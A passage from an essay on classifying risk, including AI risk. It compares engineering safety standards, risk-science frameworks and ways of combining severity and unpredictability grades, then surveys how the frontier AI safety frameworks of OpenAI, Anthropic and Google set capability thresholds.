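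Rushby doubts that DO-178B makes that factor as small as $10^{-9}$. Software had contributed to several incidents well before the aircraft involved had flown a billion hours, which suggests a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour or worse. If ordinary system testing keeps the second factor below $10^{-3}$, the chance of imperfection may be around $10^{-4}$.

An analyst who wants to keep unpredictability inside likelihood could use the same formula. The first factor would cover what people do not know about the software, the second would cover what they can test, and the product would be an ordinary likelihood. I am not yet persuaded, because the first factor is a degree of belief that no one can check, and Rushby's estimate differs from the official target by a factor of 100,000.

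The FAA declines to estimate a failure rate for software, and it also considers numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors infeasible at present. Emergency evacuations vary too much for it to work out the probabilities, so it asks for particular design features in some evacuation equipment instead.

Engineers who classify failures by severity instead of probability still have to predict what each failure would lead to. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had graded unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The code did what its requirements called for, which fits Rushby's observation years earlier that nearly all flight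 software failures come from wrong requirements rather than programming errors.

### Assuming that the software fails

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, applies to the infusion pump. To classify the software, the manufacturer assumes it will fail, with a probability of 1, and asks what harm could follow. According to LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, Class A means no injury is possible, Class B means an injury is possible but not a serious one, and Class C means death or serious injury is possible. Higher classes require more documentation and checking.

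The current text combines the 2006 edition with an amendment, the IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), which has a stability date of 2026, so a revision may follow. The amendment changed how safeguards affect the software's class. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* explains that a hardware safeguard outside the software could previously lower the class from C to B or from B to A. Now the manufacturer follows a decision tree that starts at Class C. The software goes into Class A if its failure cannot create a hazardous situation, or if the remaining risk is acceptable once the manufacturer has considered every safeguard outside the software, including clinical procedures. Otherwise, the class is B or C, depending on how severe the possible injury is.

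Without safeguards, the pump's dosing software is in Class C. With the independent circuit that stops the motor, the 2006 rules would have put it in Class B, and the amended rules can put it in Class A. Since the manufacturer has assumed that the software fails, the remaining risk depends on whether the circuit fails too. Engineers know how to measure the circuit's failure rate, so they can judge whether a rate of, say, one failure in 100,000 demands is acceptable.

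The same circuit made no difference to the pump's index under MIL-STD-882E. The two standards therefore disagree about whether a good safeguard should excuse a manufacturer from examining the code closely. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for assessing AI systems that has no empirical validation yet, is closer to MIL-STD-882E. In *R-BED*, safeguards never lower a system's consequence class, and they count in the system's favour only once someone has shown that they work under realistic failures.

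### What the driver can still do

Carmakers also assume the failure happens and then assess the circumstances. Their standard for electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, has three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure happens. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is whether the driver or other people on the road could avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of them could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

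The three grades together determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. When every grade is at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Hazards with a lower total need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a lane-keeping system wrongly steers towards the next lane at motorway speed. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars spend a lot of their time on motorways (E4). For the same software, fault and crash, the level then depends on the strength of the steering motor. If almost any driver can hold the wheel straight, controllability is C1 and the total is 8, which gives level B. If up to one driver in ten could not resist the motor in time, it is C2 and the level is C. If more drivers than that could not, it is C3 and the level is D.

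Controllability is a forecast of how people will react, so it can indirectly reflect a system's unpredictability. A driver who can resist a steady pull on the steering may do worse against an intermittent one. But a predictable pull is also graded C3, the least controllable class, if the motor is too strong for the driver to resist. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the grade which problem the car has.

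The second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) recommends it for military systems too, on the grounds that MIL-STD-882E offers little detail about what to do at each level of risk.

### Failures that someone might catch

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a team lists the ways each part of a product could fail and grades each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. The detection grade reflects how likely the planned checks are to catch the problem before the product reaches a customer, with 10 meaning almost no chance. Teams traditionally multiplied the three grades into a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000 and dealt with the highest numbers first.

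Multiplying the grades for severity, occurrence and detection also let rare occurrence or good detection offset a terrible outcome. A potentially fatal failure with grades of 10, 4 and 2 scores 80, the same as a moderate nuisance with grades of 4, 4 and 5. In 2019 the American and German automotive industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the score with an *action priority* of high, medium or low. Teams find the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Under this table, the potentially fatal failure gets a high priority and the nuisance gets a low one.

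The pump example shows that the new table does not solve the problem of software. Suppose a team has thought of key bounce and gives it 10 for severity. It gives 2 for detection because a test rig can press each key thousands of times. It has no data on occurrence and guesses 4, which makes the priority high, so somebody has to act. If it had guessed 3, the priority would have been low and nobody would have had to act.

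Khlaaf objects to using the method for AI at all, because it focuses on individual parts and so misses failures that arise from the behaviour of the whole system. The detection grade is still a useful precedent, because it measures how well people can find a problem in advance separately from how bad the problem is. However, it applies only to failures that somebody has already listed.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

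A car can cause a crash even when nothing in it has failed. Its camera system may misclassify the side of a white lorry as bright sky while the lens, chip and code all work as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of hazard, so the industry wrote another standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, including reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Under ISO 21448, developers think of every scenario a car might meet as belonging to one of four areas:

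| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Tested, and the car copes | Tested or foreseen, and the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of it, and the car would cope | Nobody has thought of it, and the car may cause harm |

Developers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They reduce the unknown hazardous area by looking for hazards through simulations, long test drives and reports from cars already on the road. A successful search makes the list of known hazards longer, which can look like bad news even though the car is no more dangerous than before. The same categories would apply to the pump, where key bounce was an unknown hazard until someone noticed it. It then became a known hazard, but was no more or less harmful.

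Nobody can list what is in the unknown hazardous area, but developers can estimate how often a car runs into it. Suppose test cars drive $n$ kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario, and let $p$ be the chance of meeting one in any given kilometre. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three million uneventful kilometres would therefore support a claim of no more than one new hazard per million kilometres. This quantifies the catch-all line that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios. The claim holds only if the test roads resemble the roads customers use and the software stays the same. After a major update, the developer has much less justification for counting the old kilometres.

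ISO 21448 is the closest engineering precedent for separate axes of predictability and harm, but it has limits as a model for classifying AI systems. It classifies scenarios, so a car as a whole has no grade for predictability. Each axis has only two values. A scenario also counts as "known" once someone has identified it, even if the car brakes on one run and not on the next.

### Substitutes and measurements

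| Scheme | What it uses where a failure probability would go | Does it grade predictability? |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, for software | How much the software controls | No, but skipped analysis counts as risk |
| DO-178C | Development work in proportion to severity | No |
| IEC 62304 | An assumption that the software fails | No |
| ISO 26262 | An assumed failure, with exposure and controllability | Only the reactions of people on the road |
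| Failure mode and effects analysis | A grade for occurrence, often a guess for software | Partly, through detection of listed failures |
| ISO 21448 | Whether anyone has identified the scenario | Yes, but for scenarios and not for whole systems |

The first four schemes would put two pumps in the same class if their possible harm and safeguards were the same, even if one ran 200 lines of carefully checked code and the other ran a neural network trained on patient records. This simplification is reasonable for conventional software, because engineers can determine severity and control from the design and have reason to think that more rigorous development leaves fewer faults.

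That reason is much weaker for a trained model, because without a blueprint even a flawless development process gives little evidence of how the model will behave. Khlaaf notes that many of the techniques used at higher levels of rigour, such as formally proving properties of the code, also have no mature equivalent for such models. A developer could do all the work that a demanding class requires and still be unable to predict the model's behaviour.

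A different weakness of assuming a failure is that engineers must know which one to assume. The method works for the drug pump because the software is connected to one motor, and the worst it can do is deliver the wrong amount of one drug. The manufacturer can assume this failure without knowing what would cause it. With a general-purpose agent that can write code, send messages and spend money, it is not clear which failure to assume. Assuming the worst imaginable one would be cautious, but it would put every such agent in the top class and so would not distinguish between them.

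Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E, but the examples use the hardware grid, which grades severity and likelihood. One example rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten, although Khlaaf also calls estimating such probabilities an open problem. The more promising proposal is to assess a model only within a stated *operating domain*, the conditions in which people have tested it and intend to use it. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each intended use, but a developer who releases it to the public does not know all of those uses in advance.

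## Grading uncertainty apart from harm, and combining the two grades

Many of the hazards that risk researchers study, such as epidemics and climate change, were not designed by anyone, so the researchers cannot replace a doubtful probability with a fact about the design, as safety engineers often do. Several have instead graded uncertainty separately. Once a hazard has more than one grade, someone has to choose a rule for combining them, and some rules lose the distinction that the extra grade made.

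### Certainty about the likelihood and about the damage

Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, two German risk researchers, proposed one such scheme in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). They grade how probable a harm is, how much damage it would do, and how certain each of those two estimates is. They also consider how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it and how strongly the public reacts. Six typical patterns get names from Greek legend:

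| Class | Likelihood | Damage | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low, with good certainty | High, with good certainty | A large dam | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Unknown | High, with good certainty | An earthquake | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Unknown | Unknown, possibly high | A sudden, runaway change in the climate | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Unknown | Unknown, but widespread and lasting | Chemicals that persist in the environment | Precautionary |
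| Cassandra | High | High, but long delayed | Gradual climate change | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Low, but many people are afraid | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

In the Cyclops class, named after the one-eyed giant, people can see the possible damage but not its likelihood. A risk-based strategy is to use ordinary risk assessment to reduce the possible damage, determine the probability and prepare for emergencies. A precautionary strategy is to limit the activity so that people can still contain or undo the harm, and to look for substitutes. A discursive strategy is to build awareness and trust, because the main problem is that people ignore a real danger or fear a small one.

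The certainty grades strongly affect which response Klinke and Renn recommend. A dam failure and an earthquake can do similar damage, but the first priority with a dam is to reduce the possible damage, while with an earthquake it is to find out how likely one is. If the damage is also unknown, they recommend precaution instead, because nobody can put a limit on the damage, even if it might turn out to be small.

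Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, also separates knowledge of likelihoods from knowledge of outcomes, but does not grade the size of either. The result is a matrix of four conditions, each of which calls for different methods:

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well understood** | *Risk*: conventional risk assessment | *Ambiguity*: methods that show how experts' rankings depend on how they frame the question |
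| **Likelihoods poorly understood** | *Uncertainty*: scenarios, ranges and tests of assumptions | *Ignorance*: monitoring, and choices that people can reverse or adapt |

The grade in Stirling's matrix determines what kind of advice experts should give. Stirling thinks a single definitive answer is appropriate only in the "risk" cell. In the other three cells, experts should report several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. The matrix doesn't grade severity, so a new toy and a new pathogen could fall in the same cell.

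Stirling's evidence comes partly from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none at all, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Grading uncertainty by the error bars in a developer's own assessment is therefore risky, because they may cover only the uncertainty that the developer thought of.

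### How strong the knowledge is

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, reports that Stirling considers it irrational and unscientific to use risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes. Aven takes the less restrictive view that an analyst can always state a probability as a degree of belief, but must also state how good the knowledge behind it is. Aven (2010) therefore describes risk with five elements, $(A, C, P, U, K)$. $A$ is the initiating event, $C$ its consequences, $P$ a subjective probability, $U$ the uncertainty about what will happen, and $K$ the background knowledge, including assumptions.

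The grade for $K$, called the *strength of knowledge*, measures how good the evidence and assumptions behind a risk estimate are. Roger Flage and Aven proposed criteria for it in 2009. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it with the required accuracy. It is weak if one or more of these conditions fail badly, for example if there are hardly any data, and moderate in cases between the two.

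Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance that its AI agent will leak customer records within a year. The same figure could rest on fairly strong knowledge, such as three years of logs for the same agent doing the same work, or on weak knowledge, such as two weeks of testing and an assumption that customers will behave like the testers. *Out of sight but still in mind* (2024) warns against dismissing a highly damaging event because of a low probability that rests on scant knowledge.

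A weak grade does not automatically forbid anything. The checklist in Aven's *Risk management* (2017) covers whether the analysts have included the strength of knowledge in their description of the risk, whether they have tried to improve it where it is weak, and whether anyone has re-examined events dismissed as too improbable to matter. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, write that the grade helps decision makers decide whether to collect more data or change the plan. They add that it is not a judgment of the analysts, who can be careful and still have weak knowledge if they have few data.

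AI researchers often leave this information out. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. Three quarters of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary.

Strength of knowledge is close to what a predictability grade would need, but it mainly covers epistemic uncertainty. Someone who has measured an AI system's run-to-run variance well could have strong knowledge of how often it fails and still be unable to predict whether it will fail on a given run.

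### When nobody can estimate the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, divides decisions differently in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008). One axis is the type of payoff, which may depend only on whether an event happens, as in a bet on who will win an election, or also on how large the event is, as in flood insurance. The other axis is the type of probability distribution. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, extreme values are so rare that no single one matters much. For example, adding the heaviest person in the world to a group of a thousand hardly changes their total weight. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, one value can be larger than all the others combined, as the wealth of the richest person in the world would be in such a group.

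Statistical methods work well for thin-tailed events, and they can work tolerably well for heavy-tailed events when all that matters is whether the event happens. Taleb's fourth quadrant covers heavy-tailed events whose size also matters. Estimates there can be badly wrong, and the errors can have serious consequences.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose every accident costs at least one million dollars, and the chance that it costs more than $x$ million is

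$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}, \quad x \ge 1$$

with a smaller $\alpha$ giving a heavier tail. Two analysts have fitted this curve to the same short record, and one gets $\alpha = 1.5$ and the other $\alpha = 1.1$. Asked whether an accident will cost more than two million, they give similar answers, 35% and 47%. But the average cost is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which is three million for the first analyst and eleven million for the second.

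Taleb recommends changing the exposure rather than improving the forecast. If a contract limits the loss from any accident to ten million, the same two analysts expect losses of about 2.4 and 3.1 million, so their disagreement hardly matters. For an AI agent, a spending limit or a database backup that the agent cannot access would limit losses in the same way.

It is hard to know which quadrant one is in, because a short record from a heavy-tailed process often looks thin-tailed until the first huge event. In *Errors, Robustness, and the Fourth Quadrant* (2009), Taleb found that a single day accounted for about 80% of the measured kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how heavy the tails are, in 56 years of American share prices. An analyst whose data missed that day would have seen a much calmer market. Taleb's axes are also not fully separate. In the fourth quadrant, people cannot predict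 the severity itself, so an analyst cannot safely grade severity first and uncertainty afterwards.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Members of the public seem to judge hazards on two axes unprompted. *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new a hazard was and whether those exposed could control it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and two factors summarised most of the pattern. Slovic called one *dread risk*, which combines potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, lack of control and unfairness. The other was *unknown risk*, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects.

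Nuclear power scored high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, and their risk judgements generally followed expected annual deaths.

How much people wanted the government to regulate a hazard depended mainly on how much they dreaded it. Unfamiliarity mattered more in their reactions to accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because everyone knows how trains work. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause much more, because it may be a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody but led to stricter and more expensive regulation of the whole industry. This reaction may be rational, because one accident should change people's estimate of a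 poorly understood risk more than that of a familiar one.

Slovic's results describe how people judge risk and do not establish how a regulator should classify it. They also do not show that severity and unpredictability are independent in the world, because factor analysis, the statistical method behind such studies, usually produces factors that are uncorrelated by construction. Dread is also broader than severity, since people can dread a hazard because it is unfair or uncontrollable.

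### Three systems under six rules

Suppose a regulator grades AI systems from 1 to 4 on severity and on unpredictability. An unpredictability grade of 1 means that an informed tester can forecast almost everything the system will do, and 4 means that nobody can. Consider three imaginary systems. A chemistry model gives working instructions for a nerve agent every time someone asks, so it gets 4 for severity and 1 for unpredictability. A refund agent sometimes pays customers too much, usually in ways its owner has learned to expect, so it gets 2 for both. A cartoon generator draws things nobody can foresee, but even the worst of them would do almost no harm, so it gets 1 for severity and 4 for unpredictability.

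The regulator could combine these grades in several ways:

| Combination rule | Chemistry model (4,1) | Refund agent (2,2) | Cartoon generator (1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two grades | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Higher of the two grades | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Grid, with the standard consistent colours | Green | Yellow | Green |
| Severity, raised one step if unpredictability is 3 or 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety margin: highest tolerable chance of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 80 |
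| Gate at severity 3 | Stop | Pass | Pass |

Multiplying the two grades loses the distinction between uncertainty and harm. A regulator who sees only a 4 cannot tell whether the system might produce a chemical weapons manual or a bad cartoon. Taking the higher grade separates the refund agent from the other two systems, but it still gives the chemistry model and the cartoon generator the same grade. It also assumes that a 4 for unpredictability is as bad as a 4 for severity, which nobody has shown.

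### What multiplication assumes

The tie at 4 depends on the numbers that the regulator happened to choose as labels. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that grades like these form an *ordinal* scale, which gives an order but no distances. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication needs a *ratio* scale, such as weight or probability, where "twice as much" means something. Krisper lists several numberings that people use for the same grades. Here are the products for the three systems under three of them:

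| Numbers for the four grades | Chemistry model | Refund agent | Cartoon generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The refund agent is the most worrying of the three systems in the second row and the least worrying in the third, though the systems themselves are unchanged.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to expected loss because multiplying probability by loss can hide something important. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, adds that there can be moral reasons to treat a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths differently from a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths. Multiplying severity by unpredictability has a further problem, because the result lacks even the clear meaning that expected loss has. If the chemistry model became harder to predict because it started refusing half of the requests, the result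 would go up even though the harm went down.

### What Cox found about grids

A grid avoids this arithmetic. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, report that weather services increasingly use grids to decide on warnings. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the usual grids of frequency and severity have serious mathematical limits.

One is poor resolution. A typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. This is partly due to *range compression*, in which very different risks get the same rating. Grids can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. An older edition of the American military safety standard would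 arguably give both the highest frequency grade, so the larger spill gets the higher risk rating. Yet the small leak loses

$$5 \times 24 \times 7 = 840 \text{ ounces} = 52.5 \text{ pounds}$$

a week, more than five times as much.

The worst errors occur when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards are the rarer ones. Cox's example is a grid with only two rows and two columns. Frequency $f$ and severity $s$ both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is low risk if both are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Now suppose that all the hazards lie on the line $f = 0.75 - s$. The true risk is

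$$f \times s = s(0.75 - s)$$

In the low-risk cell, $s$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the true risk is between 0.125 and about 0.141. In both medium-risk cells, the true risk is below 0.125, so every "medium" hazard is a smaller risk than every "low" one. The grid therefore ranks all such pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them by coin toss, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

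Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in real data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. They expected a negative correlation because blood services work hardest to eliminate the most serious infections, and found a strong one, −0.81. The risks in the lowest class differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirmed the range compression. But the grid put the real infections of its low and medium classes in the right order. They got a wrong order only after adding invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that people should keep using grids to inform decisions, but should not base decisions on the grid alone.

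Better colouring removes only some of the errors, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Risks with the same product lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, while the borders between cells run straight up and across. Some points just inside a lower-rated cell therefore always have a higher product than some points in the cell next to it. The most one can ask is that the top category (red) never contains a smaller risk than the bottom one (green), which means that red and green cells may not share an edge. With two similar conditions added, a grid of four rows and four columns in three colours has only one permissible pattern, in which the lowest row and the leftmost column are green, the four cells in the top right corner are red, and the rest are yellow. Many grids break such rules. JPT's *Risk management*,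 from an oil industry magazine, reports that most of the papers examined had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

However, applying the consistent pattern to severity and unpredictability absurdly grades the chemistry model green and the refund agent yellow. The pattern makes sense for likelihood because the lowest grade includes chances close to zero, and even a terrible harm has a small expected loss if it almost never happens. A low grade for unpredictability doesn't imply a small expected loss, since the harm may be certain. Anyone who replaces the likelihood axis of an existing grid with a predictability axis must therefore recolour the cells from scratch.

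A grid can express any rule, because its designer chooses the colour of each cell. Colouring every cell with severity 4 red, for example, would turn the grid into a gate. But when people report only the colour, readers can't tell which grade produced it. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* (2023) notes that each combination loses information. A regulator who merged likelihood and severity in one grid, then merged the result with unpredictability in another, would lose information twice.

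The two axes may also not be independent in practice. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) argues that knowledge is inevitably weak for many situations with extreme outcomes, because the extremes come from side effects that nobody has seen yet. If severity and unpredictability usually rise together, most systems would lie along one diagonal of the grid, and the second axis would add little information to the first, as Krisper says of correlated factors in general. The chemistry model and the cartoon generator show what the second axis can add, but this matters only if systems like them are common enough.

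### One step up, or a wider margin

A regulator could also start from the severity grade and raise it by one step when knowledge is weak or behaviour is hard to predict. This is more cautious than multiplying the two grades, because good predictability can never lower the class. In the example, the chemistry model stays at 4. The cartoon generator moves up only from 1 to 2, because unpredictability can add at most one step.

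This rule still hides the two separate grades from anyone who sees only the final class. The refund agent and the cartoon generator are both in class 2, although the agent needs better checks on payments and the generator may need nothing. A chemistry model graded (4,4) would also get the same class as one graded (4,1), because the classes go no higher.

More uncertainty does not always mean a greater chance of harm. Wilson and colleagues give an example from American hiring, where a common test treats a selection process as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If the expected ratio is 85%, a wider spread of possible results makes an unfair result over 60% more probable. If the expected ratio is 75%, it makes an unfair result less probable, because more of the possible results are above 80%. Raising the class whenever uncertainty is high is therefore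 a precaution, and a regulator should not present it as an estimate of the risk.

Engineers more often use a *safety margin*. If they are not sure how much a beam can carry, they design it to carry several times the expected load. Aven applied this idea to risk in *Practical Implications of the New Risk Perspectives* (2013). If the estimated probability is just below the limit, the risk is acceptable only when the knowledge behind it is strong. If the estimate is far below the limit, moderate knowledge is enough. If the knowledge is weak, the probability should count for little, however low it is.

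The figures in the comparison of the six rules come from a simpler version. With severity $s$, unpredictability $u$ and a margin $m$ for each extra grade of unpredictability, the highest tolerable chance of harm is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{10^{-s}}{m^{\,u-1}}$$

With $m = 2$, this gives one in 10,000 for the chemistry model, one in 200 for the refund agent and one in 80 for the cartoon generator. The chemistry model fails immediately, because it causes harm far more often than that. With $m = 10$, however, the limits become one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so the regulator would hold the cartoon generator to the same standard as the chemistry model. Taking logarithms shows why:

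$$-\log_{10} p_{\max} = s + (u-1)\log_{10} m$$

The margin is calculated by converting one grade to the other's scale, at a rate someone chose, and adding the two. This merges the grades again, but more openly than multiplying them does, because anyone can see the rate and dispute it.

A margin also needs an estimate to apply to, and it helps only if the estimate's error is no larger than the margin. A tenfold margin would not have covered the 100,000-fold gap between Rushby's rough estimate for flight software and the official target.

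### Gates

A *gate* is a combination rule in which a bad enough grade on one axis decides the outcome, regardless of the grade on the other. A gate at severity 3 blocks the chemistry model, however predictable it is. The European AI Act's severity-first approach works in much the same way. A gate uses only the order of the grades, so renumbering them from 0 or doubling the steps makes no difference.

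A severity gate alone still lets both the refund agent and the cartoon generator through. To separate all three systems, the regulator needs a second gate, for unpredictability, that triggers a different precaution. For example, severity of 3 or more could require approval from an outside body, and unpredictability of 3 or more could require a limited trial with close monitoring. The chemistry model would then need outside approval, the cartoon generator would need a trial, and the refund agent would need neither. A system graded 3 or more on both axes would need both.

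In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven defines food as safe if the judged probabilities of undesirable events are sufficiently small and the knowledge supporting those probabilities is sufficiently strong. A food with tiny estimated risks but hardly any studies behind them would fail the second condition, and a thoroughly studied poison would fail the first. More research might allow the food to meet the definition, but not the poison.

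The main weakness of gates is that a system just below the threshold faces no extra requirements while one just above it faces all of them, which gives developers a strong reason to argue about borderline grades. Krisper describes this problem in the car industry, where a slightly lower score can move a borderline component from the most demanding safety level to the next one down and halve the development effort. Two gates give developers two thresholds to argue about, and the unpredictability grade may be the easier one to dispute because it depends on what the assessor knows as well as on the system.

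Some proposals for AI use uncertainty to choose the method of classification and do not grade it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting advanced AI systems into tiers by expected harm, which merges likelihood and severity. In its example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% respectively might both be unacceptable. If the error bars are too large, the paper would define the tiers by scenarios instead of numbers, with the top tier for a harmful scenario that has happened in full and lower tiers for partial versions. If even that is impossible, it would use the system's capabilities.

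The threshold between these methods sorts risks by how uncertain they are, much like the borders in Stirling's matrix. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), rigorous quantitative methods do not exist yet for assessing many AI risks, so the threshold may send these risks to the fallback methods. Those methods define tiers by scenarios or capabilities and do not record how uncertain the assessors were. As a result, a system that is dangerous in a well-understood way can end up in the same tier as one that nobody understands.

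## What frontier AI safety frameworks score

Most large AI developers already sort their models mainly by capability. They explain how in *frontier AI safety frameworks*, documents that describe which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. A framework usually sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's rules require stronger safeguards.

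The editions in force in late 2026 differ in age. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and a rewrite is under way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. That was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

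None of the three companies grades unpredictability. Their uncertainty about a model still affects how they treat it, but in less visible ways.

### Severity fixes the thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as *severe* if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. These two thresholds may differ in severity. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues gave to experts, a few thousand deaths would be "severe", while damage above 100 billion dollars is "catastrophic". Anthropic has no general figure for *catastrophic risk* and describes it through examples, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It sets a more concrete standard for new biological and chemical weapons, which is an event about as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

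Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. That set becomes a threshold, called a *critical capability level*. Testers then check how close each new model is to it. Google therefore judges severity mostly when it writes the threshold, and the tests measure capability.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the *High* threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the *Critical* threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.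 OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified them.

OpenAI's step from High to Critical mixes severity with novelty. The company says that new methods of cyberattack are generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". "Unpredictable" here means that defenders may not foresee the attack, which is similar to the unfamiliarity that Slovic found in public reactions to hazards. The model that helps with the attack could still behave the same way every time.

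Google's two steps differ more clearly in severity. Critical levels cover severe harm, and since April 2026 *tracked capability levels* have covered harm that is significant but not severe. Rijo counts five critical levels and two tracked ones. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses critical and tracked levels separately.

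### Likelihood in words

If a model reaches none of Google's levels, Google considers the risk acceptable without estimating a likelihood, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to serious harm. If the model reaches a level for misuse, Google judges the risk that remains after safeguards. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can already do, and how frequent and severe related events have been. At least one of the thresholds also includes likelihood. According to Rijo, a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to attackers produces additional *expected* harm on a severe scale, and expected harm combines likelihood with severity.

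OpenAI likewise evaluates how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards sections mostly do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Anthropic no longer lists exact controls for each future threshold. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report describing what its models can do, how they behave and how much risk remains.

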